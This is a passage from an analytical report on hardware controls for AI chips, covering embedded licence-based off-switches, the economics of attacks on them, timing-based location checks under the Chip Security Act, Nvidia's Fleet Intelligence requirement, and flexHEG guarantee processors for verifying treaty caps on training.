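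When the chip starts, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, which usually reaches the licence issuer through the owner. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old one. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, adds to its allowance and counts down as the chip works. Because the key is public, a buyer who reads it out learns nothing useful. The chip stops if it receives no new licences, so nobody needs to send an "off" signal, which matters if the chip is in an unknown warehouse with no internet connection.

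The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Petrie estimates that each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

This design raises u. An attacker who wants the whole chip has to disable nearly every block without damaging the working circuits beside it. Suppose that each of 10,000 attempts on a chip has a 99.99% chance of success, and that a single failure ruins the chip. Only about 37% of chips would survive. If a locked chip costs $30,000, the ruined chips alone would add more than $50,000 to the cost of each working one. Even if the laboratory work were free, the attacker could fail on no more than about one block in 35,000 to keep the cost of breakage below the invented V of $10,000. Real attackers might do better, for example by keeping a damaged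 chip running with some of its parts switched off.

The calculation assumes that each block needs a separate attack. A mistake in the blocks' logic, or theft of the issuer's signing key, would defeat them all at once, and u would fall to almost nothing. Petrie therefore recommends putting several independently designed kinds of block on each chip, including some that would survive a break in the cryptography. He also recommends having several parties sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. Another weakness, according to Ansari, is that the blocks are exposed across the chip with no single protective boundary. Petrie lists a sealed enclosure as an additional defence.

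The main opponent Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with about $1 billion and real hardware expertise that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. It is hiding from the police rather than from a treaty inspector. Its budget comes to $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, which is more than most buyers would pay to unlock one, and $1,000 per chip for a million. The more ambitious version of the design has to withstand a state that attacks openly, may have helped make the chips and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography.

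So far the embedded off-switch is only a design. A chip firm would have to agree to build it into a new generation of chips, and a flaw in the blocks could stop honest customers' chips from working. Operators of data centres cut off from the internet might also object to sending out the roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers that the blocks need to get their licences.

### How much strength is enough

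A control on exported chips doesn't need to be perfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes location checks and licences in firmware to reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work, and accepts that these features won't be perfectly secure. If half of the smugglers' customers can't unlock their chips, the control has achieved much of its purpose.

Having to work on each chip separately also limits an attacker, because a company training a large model needs thousands of chips that run reliably for weeks. The company also needs them soon, since chips lose value while its engineers look for a way to unlock them. If a chip's value is spread evenly over four years and the engineers take 18 months to find a method, the first batch will have lost more than a third of its value by then. They could then use the method on later batches of the same design without that delay.

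Whether an attack pays depends on the buyer's alternatives as well as on the lock. In the invented example, V was $10,000 because a domestic chip would leave the buyer $20,000 better off. If that chip improved until it left the buyer $27,000 better off, V would fall to $3,000, and the attack that cost $4,000 a chip would no longer pay at any scale. A buyer who fears that a foreign government could switch off its chips may value the domestic chip more.

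American policy is changing these alternatives too. The United States has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) think this helps Chinese firms ease their shortage of computing power in the short term. The sales probably also make it less worthwhile to break the lock on a smuggled newer chip. Tang and Tran found no sign that the sales were slowing China's effort to build its own chips, so those chips may also keep lowering V. But if V fell because China no longer needed the locked chip, it would be odd to call the lock a success.

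Old chips without locks could make a new lock look stronger than it is, because few buyers will bother to attack the new chips while smugglers can supply plenty of old ones. As the old stock ages, V rises, so the lock may not face serious attacks until several years after its introduction.

Sytsma (2026) takes a similar view of controls in general in the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*. Measures that raise the cost of acquiring an AI capability mostly affect people who are close to finding it worth acquiring. They delay its spread but may not contain it permanently, because hardware and algorithms keep getting cheaper. On that view, a lock that holds for three years could be worth having even if everyone expects it to fail in the fourth.

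Much of this reasoning doesn't hold for a state, which only has to pay F once for a whole country. A company with 5,000 chips may decide that a $100 million research programme isn't worthwhile, since it would add $20,000 to the cost of each chip. A government could pay for the same programme and give the method to every company that needs it. If the country held 500,000 locked chips, F would come to $200 per chip. CNAS thinks large volumes of AI chips are likely being smuggled into China, so a large N is plausible. A government might also value the chips more than any company does, for military reasons, which would raise V.

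Batch keys provide limited protection. If the 500,000 chips came in ten batches and the state had to spend $100 million to steal each batch's signing key, the cost would rise from $200 a chip to $2,000, still well below $10,000.

A state could also spend money to lower u. The difficult physical attack in the table has an F of $20 million and a u of $12,000. If another $500 million for automated equipment cut u to $3,000, the total would be $107,000 a chip for the company with 5,000 chips, but about $4,000 a chip for the state with 500,000. An attack that had lost money at every scale would now be profitable for the state. O'Gara and colleagues also report that some of the instruments used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper and easier to obtain.

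Manufacturers can redesign the lock for each new generation of chips, so that the state has to defeat it again. If defeating each redesign cost the state $1 billion, and it obtained 500,000 chips of every generation, the fixed cost F would still add only $2,000 a chip. The rest of the protection has to come from the per-chip cost u, after the state has reduced it as far as it can. No chipmaker has built an embedded off-switch, so nobody knows how high u would be for a national laboratory.

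## Exported chips whose owners have agreed to be checked

A cloud company in Malaysia that buys American AI chips legally has much more to lose than a company with smuggled servers. The legal buyer wants the next generation of chips and would lose customers if its supply stopped. If it accepts checks as a condition of sale, it becomes a licensed owner, and much of the reasoning about treaty partners applies to it.

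Suppose such a company could sell 500 chips to a smuggler for $20,000 more than each is worth to it, a gain of $10 million, but would lose $40 million in business if its American supplier caught it and cut it off. By the earlier deterrence inequality, diverting the chips stops being profitable once the chance of being caught and cut off passes 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. Fairly modest checks could achieve that. But the same export rules also have to deal with shell companies set up for a single order, which lose nothing when the supplier cuts them off.

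### How chips reach someone who never agreed

AI chip designers often don't sell to the final user, and a chip can be diverted each time it is sold. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches that user.

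The buyers on paper can look ordinary. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with its chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

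Nobody knows how many chips have been diverted to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the true total at 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's computing power for AI. Tavenner quotes another estimate, of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 alone.

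Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of chip smuggling is hidden. If 50% is hidden, the documented cases imply a total of about 600,000, close to Epoch AI's median. If 90% is hidden, they imply about three million, nearly twice Epoch's upper limit.

### What a timing check proves

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. It therefore can't be on the Chinese mainland or in Hainan, China's southern island, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A chip just across the border in Malaysia should easily answer in time, even though signals in cables travel slower than light in a vacuum and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

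The location check is harder for honest owners to pass near China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under a millisecond, signing time included. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours timing over GPS because it is harder to falsify, though much less precise. An owner can feed a GPS receiver false satellite signals but can't make a reply travel faster than light.

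A quick reply to a location check shows only that the chip's private key is nearby, since the owner may have copied the key into a decoy. If the reply is slow, the chip may have moved, or the network may just be congested.

A missing reply doesn't prove that a chip has been smuggled. The chip may have failed, or the owner may have switched it off or installed it in a data centre with no outside connection. Suppose officials check 100,000 chips, of which 500 have been smuggled and don't reply. If another 1% don't reply for innocent reasons, only about a third of the roughly 1,500 unresponsive chips have been smuggled.

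An agreement with the owner can make a chip's silence more informative, for example by giving the owner two weeks to reconnect the chip or show it to an inspector, and treating failure to do either as a breach. Honest owners could then clear most of the 1,000 innocent cases. Without owners who respond, officials would have only the serial numbers of the 1,500 silent chips. Officials could also look for patterns, since 400 silent chips from one reseller are more suspicious than 400 scattered among fifty data centres.

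### What CSET found

In October 2026 CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, in which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five categories of methods for finding exported chips. Officials can inspect chips on site, ask the owner to mail them in, or inspect them by video. They can also rely on inventory software, or locate a chip electronically. Electronic methods use satellites, the networks the chip connects to, or the time it takes to reply, a technique CSET calls ping-based location verification.

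CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspections and timing checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommended that BIS, the export control office, at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

The researchers then compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. Once the servers are running, checking another chip costs very little, whereas an inspector has to travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. At the prices in the Russian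 case, $12.5 million would buy about 330 chips.

CSET still found serious limitations in timing checks. Feldgoise expects them to produce leads for investigators and make smugglers spend money to evade them, but says nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. A smuggler who has copied a chip's key would pass every timing check, and only counting the chips would reveal it. That is a good reason to keep some inspections, which CSET recommends as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases.

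### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. An amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August required each covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before it is exported. The version that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June has a looser requirement, a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to destinations of concern. The Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to impose the requirement. It would cover exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, such as a Malaysian distributor reselling a server to another Malaysian company.

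A mechanism can be entirely off the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options of very different strength. One is a "company attestation", here meaning a declaration by the company rather than a statement signed by the chip.

| Option | What officials learn | An easy way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Company declaration | What the company claims | Sign a false declaration |
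| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the racks that day | Show borrowed or relabelled chips |
| Signal from the chip | Roughly where the chip's key is, on any day | Copy the key into a decoy |

According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the text that a House committee approved in March requires only one of the options, and Commerce chooses which. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which could take place on known dates and so give an owner time to prepare. The criticism is sound, but Commerce could require random visits in its regulations.

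*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a duty on exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The treaty rule similarly requires owners to report a damaged enclosure, but here the duty falls on a seller who may never see the chip again and can report only what it learns from its software or its customers. The sales contract would therefore have to require the owner to report damage to the seller.

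The Act also has a clause against requiring kill switches or geofencing (software that disables a device outside a set area), as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out. A chip that failed its location check would therefore keep working. On privacy, the group says timing software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and couldn't reveal what the chip was computing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that any required location feature could make American chips less secure. Any new firmware can contain flaws, but a flaw in a feature that only answers challenges should do less harm than one in a feature that can stop the chip.

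In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, also questioned whether the checks would work, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't reply to the magazine's request for confirmation.

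Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. But Transformer describes a demonstration of timing checks on H100 chips, and James Petrie, who designed the firmware licence and the embedded off-switch, says Nvidia's own documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary keys. IAPS thought a systematic version might take as little as six months. The objection that the checks are infeasible therefore looks weak where the owner cooperates. Neither the demonstration nor Foster's conversation shows whether the keys would survive an owner who wants to extract them.

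The Chip Security Act has moved quickly this year but is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, cited several unnamed sources who said it was one of three chip bills due to go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the bills needed. On 4 December negotiators were expected to release the defence bill within days. The final wording could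 still change which options Commerce may accept.

### Nvidia's requirement for overseas cloud companies

On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are younger cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Nvidia says the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The company also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. IANS (*Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026) and other news agencies reported the requirement on 1 December, two days before Huang testified in the Senate.

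According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia's tracking software estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delays. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is a large number for a tool introduced a year ago but well below the lowest estimate of the amount of hardware smuggled to China. The software is free. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expected the announcement to matter most to Nvidia's partners in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

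These companies are clearly licensed owners, and they could lose their supply if they stopped reporting. The weak point is enforcement, because Nvidia loses a customer each time it cuts off a provider, much as a government harms its own interests when it responds to a treaty breach. The requirement will probably deter more if BIS also sees the missing reports and can refuse licences by itself.

A provider can also defeat the purpose of the export rules without moving any chips, by renting them to a barred company over the internet. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott cites reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where chips are from checks on who uses them and what for.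 Fleet Intelligence addresses the location checks. Nvidia says it is also applying the new US rules on remote access worldwide, but those rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

### Selling more to buyers who accept checks

Several proposals would reward buyers who accept stronger security. RAND's offline licensing proposal would exempt secure chips from some controls, and CNAS suggested in 2024 that licences for a destination should depend on a chip's security features. CNAS (2025) recommended software that lets an owner prove its chip is not in China. An honest cloud company would welcome this software if the proof brought faster approval or a larger quota.

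A reward for accepting checks, such as a larger chip quota, gives the owner something to lose, so the same check deters cheating more. It may also help separate honest buyers from those who plan to divert chips, because diverters have more reason to refuse the checks and settle for a small quota. Refusal is therefore a useful warning, but acceptance is only weak evidence of honesty because some diverters might accept the checks if they think they can cheat.

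The main drawback is that larger sales leave more chips to divert. Suppose a country may buy 20,000 chips a year without checks and 5% of them, or 1,000 chips, are diverted. If the government raises the quota to 50,000 in return for checks, the share diverted has to fall below 2% before the deal reduces smuggling. In general, that share has to fall by a larger factor than sales grow. A government might accept some extra diversion for the sake of trade or alliances, but it should know how much it is accepting. Officials can't tell whether 5% or 2% of the chips are diverted if they have only a company's word on where the chips are.

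The reward also does less to keep the buyer compliant once it has the chips it wants. A cloud company that has received all 50,000 chips and plans to leave the business has little reason to fear losing its quota. Sellers could release the chips in batches, sending each one only if the chips in the previous batch still respond to checks. The final batch would be unprotected unless the buyer had put down a deposit or had other business with the seller.

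Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and calling for several layers of control. This is a strong argument against basing a larger quota on timing checks alone. It is weaker against a deal that also includes random inspections, because an owner who copies a chip's keys to pass the timing checks would still have to explain the missing chip to inspectors.

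### Accountable owners and the people they sell to

A treaty partner's altered chips stay in its data centre, where an inspector can examine the seals. If a licensed owner sells chips to a smuggler, any broken seals leave with them and the inspector cannot examine them. Tamper evidence on the chip therefore matters less for detecting smuggling than an accurate register of serial numbers and someone to count the chips. Seals are more useful when the owner keeps the chips and has agreed to limits on how it uses them.

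To prevent diversion, the chip mainly has to protect its key. A smuggler who wants a diverted chip to appear to be at its old address must extract the key without ruining the chip, for less than the profit on the sale. This is the attacker's inequality for locked chips, with the smuggler's margin replacing the chip's extra value to its buyer. At a margin of $20,000 per chip, the difficult physical attack in the earlier table would be profitable across 10,000 chips, at $14,000 each, but not across 500, at $52,000 each. If random inspections also have a good chance of finding the decoys, the key may be secure enough even if a well-equipped laboratory could extract it.

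Shell companies need a different remedy, because the threat of a damaged reputation doesn't deter them. Sellers could limit a new customer's first order to 500 chips and refuse a second until those chips had responded to checks for six months. If each shell company could place only one order before its chips stopped responding, smugglers would need 900 shell companies to move 450,000 chips. A government could perhaps still manage that, and the limit would inconvenience honest new companies. The CSIS report mentions an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

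The location check does little once a chip reaches its final holder. A chip that stops responding may lead officials to the reseller that lost it, and AI Frontiers argues that this helps BIS direct its limited staff. But the new holder can ignore the challenges and use the chip at full speed, and the clause against kill switches would prevent Commerce from requiring anything else. Foster wants to go further. Newsroom America reports that he plans to introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, which would be verified before a chip could connect. Such a rule would still bind the chip after several resales, but the chip would then have to resist engineers who don't need to keep a supplier's goodwill.

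## What treaties demand that export controls do not

An exporter can keep the design of a chip's controls secret, because the buyer must take the chip as it is or go without. Aarne and Petrie accept that a mechanism for enforcing one state's export controls doesn't have to be internationally trustworthy, though they think openness would still help trade. A treaty partner has to install the mechanism in its own data centres, next to its most valuable models, and a rival may have helped to build it. The partner will want to check that the device has no spying function or hidden off switch, and that the rival hasn't left itself a way to cheat.

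A treaty partner can also renounce the treaty later. Designers of export controls assume from the start that the chips' owner never agreed to the controls. Treaty designers have to decide whether the controls should keep working after a partner renounces the treaty, and their decision affects how tamper-proof the controls must be.

### China's complaint about the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulator said, citing unnamed American experts, that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. It also referred to American lawmakers who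 wanted tracking in exported chips, two of whom had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. It told Nvidia to explain itself and submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The following week it published a longer reply in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia argued that the government's access had undermined users' confidence.

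A denial couldn't settle the matter, because a company that had planted a backdoor would also deny it. The regulator didn't describe any test that had found a backdoor in the H20. Outsiders can't examine the chip's full design, so neither side could easily prove its case.

Nvidia's objection to controls that could disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent applies less to a treaty, because the control would be public and both states would have agreed to it. But its warning about single points of failure still applies, because the key that signs operating licences is one.

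The regulator may have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chipmakers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described China letting in Nvidia's more powerful H200 only case by case while domestic chips took over the market. Import licences could serve that industrial policy even if China had no fear of backdoors. Still, the regulator had pointed to a proposal in Congress, not an existing legal requirement. A treaty that reused chips first built for American export controls would probably face the same suspicion.

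### Inside a flexHEG device

FlexHEG tries to reduce the amount of hardware that rivals have to trust. It adds a small processor, which both sides can examine, to an AI chip that they may not be able to. Under a treaty that caps training, the version that Petrie and colleagues and Petrie and Aarne describe would work roughly like this:

1. A factory seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a simpler chip, the guarantee processor.
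2. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. It encrypts outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it.
3. The guarantee processor counts the AI chip's operations. When it sends results to another device, it attaches the count.
4. When training ends, it signs a statement that the model took fewer operations than the cap. The owner passes this to the other state, which doesn't learn the exact total or how the model works.
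5. If someone cuts into the enclosure, it erases the key that signs these statements. In a treaty that enforces rules, it also ruins the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

A count of operations across a cluster can include the same work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back, the two have done 3,000 in total. If each message carried only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. So each message carries a list with a separate entry for every contributing chip, and the receiver keeps the highest figure for each. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list of a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that such chips exchange.

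An owner could also split a long training run into short ones, feeding the half-trained model back in each time as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne would hold back outside data until an auditor has vouched for it, or for several months. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a run of 10^27 operations would need ten stages with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (They count ten waits and 30 months.)

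The enclosure's alarm runs on circuits separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely. This should reassure an owner who fears a hidden off switch, if the owner can confirm it. The flexHEG designers would therefore publish the plans and software. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose an open three-year, $30 million research programme, so that independent researchers can look for backdoors. Specialists would also take some chips apart and image the circuits to check that they match the plans.

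### Measuring warheads without revealing them

Nuclear scientists have faced a similar problem. An inspector can confirm that a closed container holds plutonium from a warhead by measuring the radiation that comes through its wall, but the full measurement could reveal how the warhead is built. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way to check such material without exposing its secrets. Their solution was an information barrier, a shielded system that takes the measurement inside and shows only a simple result, such as a green light if the container holds weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass and a red light if it doesn't.

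The host must check that the box doesn't leak secrets (certification), and the inspector must check that the host hasn't rigged the green light (authentication). The host won't let an inspector take home a box that has measured a real warhead, since it might have stored secret data. The host can instead build several identical boxes and let the inspector pick some at random to dismantle before the host uses the rest. From 2007 Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, worked together on an information barrier with simple electronics that both could understand. In 2009 they staged an inspection in which Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspector.

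The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without its agreement entering into force. Its work suggests that scientists from rival states can agree on how a shared instrument should function, but it's weak evidence that their governments will then rely on one.

Random selection would work for AI chips too. Inspectors would have to choose which chips to dismantle before the owner used them, because used chips might contain traces of the owner's models. But a guarantee processor would be much harder to examine than a warhead detector, and few people could do it as thoroughly. The detector performs a few fixed checks now and then, while the guarantee processor runs all day and accepts new software. Petrie and Aarne would ideally make it fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

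### Sabotage by the other side

A state that helps make the devices could plant a weakness for its own use, such as an enclosure that a particular laser can get through unnoticed. It could also attack its rival's chips. Petrie and Aarne mention a hidden function that shuts chips down on a signal or a timer, or introduces small errors that spoil the work. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges by secretly changing their speed.

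Random dismantling would catch some of this tampering. To cripple its rival's data centres, the saboteur would have to alter a large share of the chips. If it altered a tenth of them, dismantling 30 would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one, provided the specialists recognised the alteration. At $30,000 a chip, the test would destroy $900,000 of hardware, a small sum for a state. But the same test would almost certainly miss a single altered chip, which might be all a spy needs.

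The owner can also protect itself against spying by keeping the data centre off the internet, bringing licences in through a one-way data link, and reading every signed statement before sending it out. The owner would then be running its own information barrier. A dishonest processor might still hide a few bits in a signature, so the treaty should fix the format of the statements and leave no spare room in them.

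Dismantling chips won't reveal a weakness in the published design, because every chip will match the plans. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose that experts from both sides justify each design choice to one another, so that a choice without a good reason would stand out. They expect this to work less well for the enclosure than for software, because engineers have fewer ways to prove that a physical defence is sound.

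Aarne and Petrie propose factory machines that produce only the agreed design unless an international representative authorises a change. Each line's chips would go to randomly chosen testing sites not run by the manufacturer, and intelligence agencies would be rewarded for breaking into the process. The AI chip itself remains a problem because its design would probably stay secret. The guarantee processor could block a shutdown signal from outside, but not a timer already running inside the AI chip. A state using its rival's AI chips would still have to trust the maker or inspect the chips more deeply than flexHEG requires.

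States that can't agree on one guarantee processor could use two, one made by each bloc, and have the device lock down whenever their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then cheat through its own processor, but either could stop the other's chips by making its processor disagree. With three processors and a majority vote, no single maker could stop the chip, but any two makers could cheat together. The blocs would also need to find a third maker they both trusted.

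### Who can change the rules

The treaty partners will need to update the software as engineers find flaws and AI changes. FlexHEG chips would accept an update only if enough of the states on a fixed list had signed it. The number of signatures determines how many states can force a change on the others and how many can prevent one. With five signatories, the choices would be:

| Signatures needed | Who can pass an update | Who can block it |
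|---|---|---|
| Five | Only all five together | Any one state |
| Four | Any four, over the objection of the fifth | Any two states |
| Three | Any three, over the objection of the others | Any three states |

If an update needs k of n votes, n − k + 1 voters can block it. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. They expect major states to insist on a veto, since the others could otherwise write a rule that slowed one country's chips.

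A veto is more dangerous if updates expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each update a lifetime, perhaps three months, after which the chip locks unless its owner has installed a new one. Otherwise, an owner could keep the old rules by not installing updates. But a state that had secretly removed the controls from its own chips could refuse to sign the next update and lock everyone else's.

One safeguard against deadlock is to let some of the states extend the life of an existing update. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. If a majority were needed and there were only three signatories, two could refuse to extend the third's update unless it met their demands. Another safeguard is a minimum that nobody can revoke, such as the right to run small computations. This would keep the chips partly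 useful in a deadlock, but the signatories might be unable to repair a flaw in that minimum without the owners' cooperation.

### A treaty that reports and a treaty that enforces

Under a verification-only treaty, each chip owner can stop sending signed statements at any time and its chips will keep working. The other states can then respond as they see fit. Updates can be voluntary because each statement identifies the software version that produced it. Nobody needs the power to stop a rival's chips, which removes much of the Chinese regulator's complaint.

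A treaty that enforces its rules needs chips that refuse forbidden work, under rules no state can change alone. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that chips should prevent violations as well as deter them, because a catastrophe could make any later punishment pointless. The third volume of the flexHEG study, whose first volume Ammann co-wrote, leans towards verification because, in its model of two rival blocs, a state would gain more from being first to break enforcing chips than verifying ones.

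The disagreement is about how much harm one violation could do before other states reacted. If breaking the treaty would give a state only a modest lead, enforcement would add risks for little benefit.

Chips can also enforce some rules better than others. A chip can enforce a cap on the number of operations, but it can't detect whether someone searching software for weaknesses means to repair or exploit them, because the computation is the same.

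The mechanism would also take time to put into effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with it built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work to replace older chips in leading AI development. Until then, a state could break the rules using its older chips, so inspectors would still have to track them.

### When a partner quits

If a treaty only provides for verification, a state that renounces it can immediately use its chips for forbidden training runs. In the earlier example, where such a run takes 100,000 chips four days, the state could finish the model before other governments agreed on a response.

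If the chips themselves enforce the treaty's limits, a state must break their controls before it can exceed those limits. By then it is an open adversary with a whole fleet of chips, and it may know the devices better than any buyer of smuggled chips because it helped design and inspect them.

A lock strong enough to deter an export buyer could still fail against a treaty state. In the export example, the difficult physical attack cost $12,000 a chip, but an unlocked chip was worth only $10,000 more to the buyer than a domestic one. A state with a million treaty chips that are about to lock has already paid for them and can't quickly replace them. If each is worth $30,000 to it, the attack would be worthwhile even if it also required a $1 billion research programme, which would raise the cost to only $13,000 a chip. Letting the chips carry on with ordinary work would reduce the state's incentive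 to break them all, though it might still want several thousand for the forbidden run.

The lock might still delay the run. Suppose the state's engineers unlock r chips a day and each chip starts work on the run at once. After t days the chips have done about r × t²/2 chip-days of work. The run needs 400,000 chip-days, so it takes about √(800,000/r) days.

| Chips freed | Days until the run is finished | Chips freed by then |
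|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 at once | 4 | 100,000 |
| 5,000 a day | 13 | 63,000 |
| 500 a day | 40 | 20,000 |
| 50 a day | 126 | 6,300 |
| 5 a day | 400 | 2,000 |

Because of the square root, making the work a hundred times slower makes the delay only ten times longer. The table also assumes that the state already knows how to free a chip. If it found the method in secret while still a member, the delay starts on the day it leaves. If it has to find one afterwards, the research time adds to the delay.

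Treaties usually let members leave after giving notice. The NPT requires three months, and North Korea invoked that clause before its final withdrawal. Chips that kept enforcing a treaty forever would take away a right that states value and give a departing member good reason to attack them. Aarne and Petrie mention commitments that last for a limited time, and negotiators could apply the same idea to withdrawal by having the chips unlock automatically a year after a state gives notice. The lock would then have to hold for one year against a state that knew it could wait instead of attacking the chips.

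### Leaving by making new chips

According to the flexHEG study, a state able to make its own AI chips could also gradually leave even an enforcing treaty without tampering with its old chips, by producing new ones that lack the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie think the other states would have a chance to react.

The state's factories determine how gradual the exit is. A country that made a million AI chips a year would produce about 2,700 a day and, by the same formula, could finish the forbidden run about 17 days after the first unrestricted chips came off the line. Its preparations would give more warning if the mechanism is part of the AI chip itself, because engineers would have to change the design and put new chips through months of manufacturing. If the factory normally adds the enclosure and guarantee processor to a finished chip, it could simply leave them off.

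Aarne and Petrie suggest deliberately spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. In 2025 they noted that no single state had a complete domestic supply chain for these chips. The plan would conflict with the aims of the two most important signatories, the United States and China, which are both spending heavily to depend less on foreign suppliers. Without such a plan, an enforcing treaty can delay a chip-making state but can't restrain it indefinitely. Its members would still need inspectors in the factories, as they would under a treaty that only verified compliance.

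### Does a stronger chip become harder to trust?

If a chip destroys itself when opened, its owner can't inspect it to check that it works as claimed. Random sampling partly solves this, because the owner can open other chips from the same batch. This helps only if the two sides choose the samples fairly and specialists know what the inside should look like.

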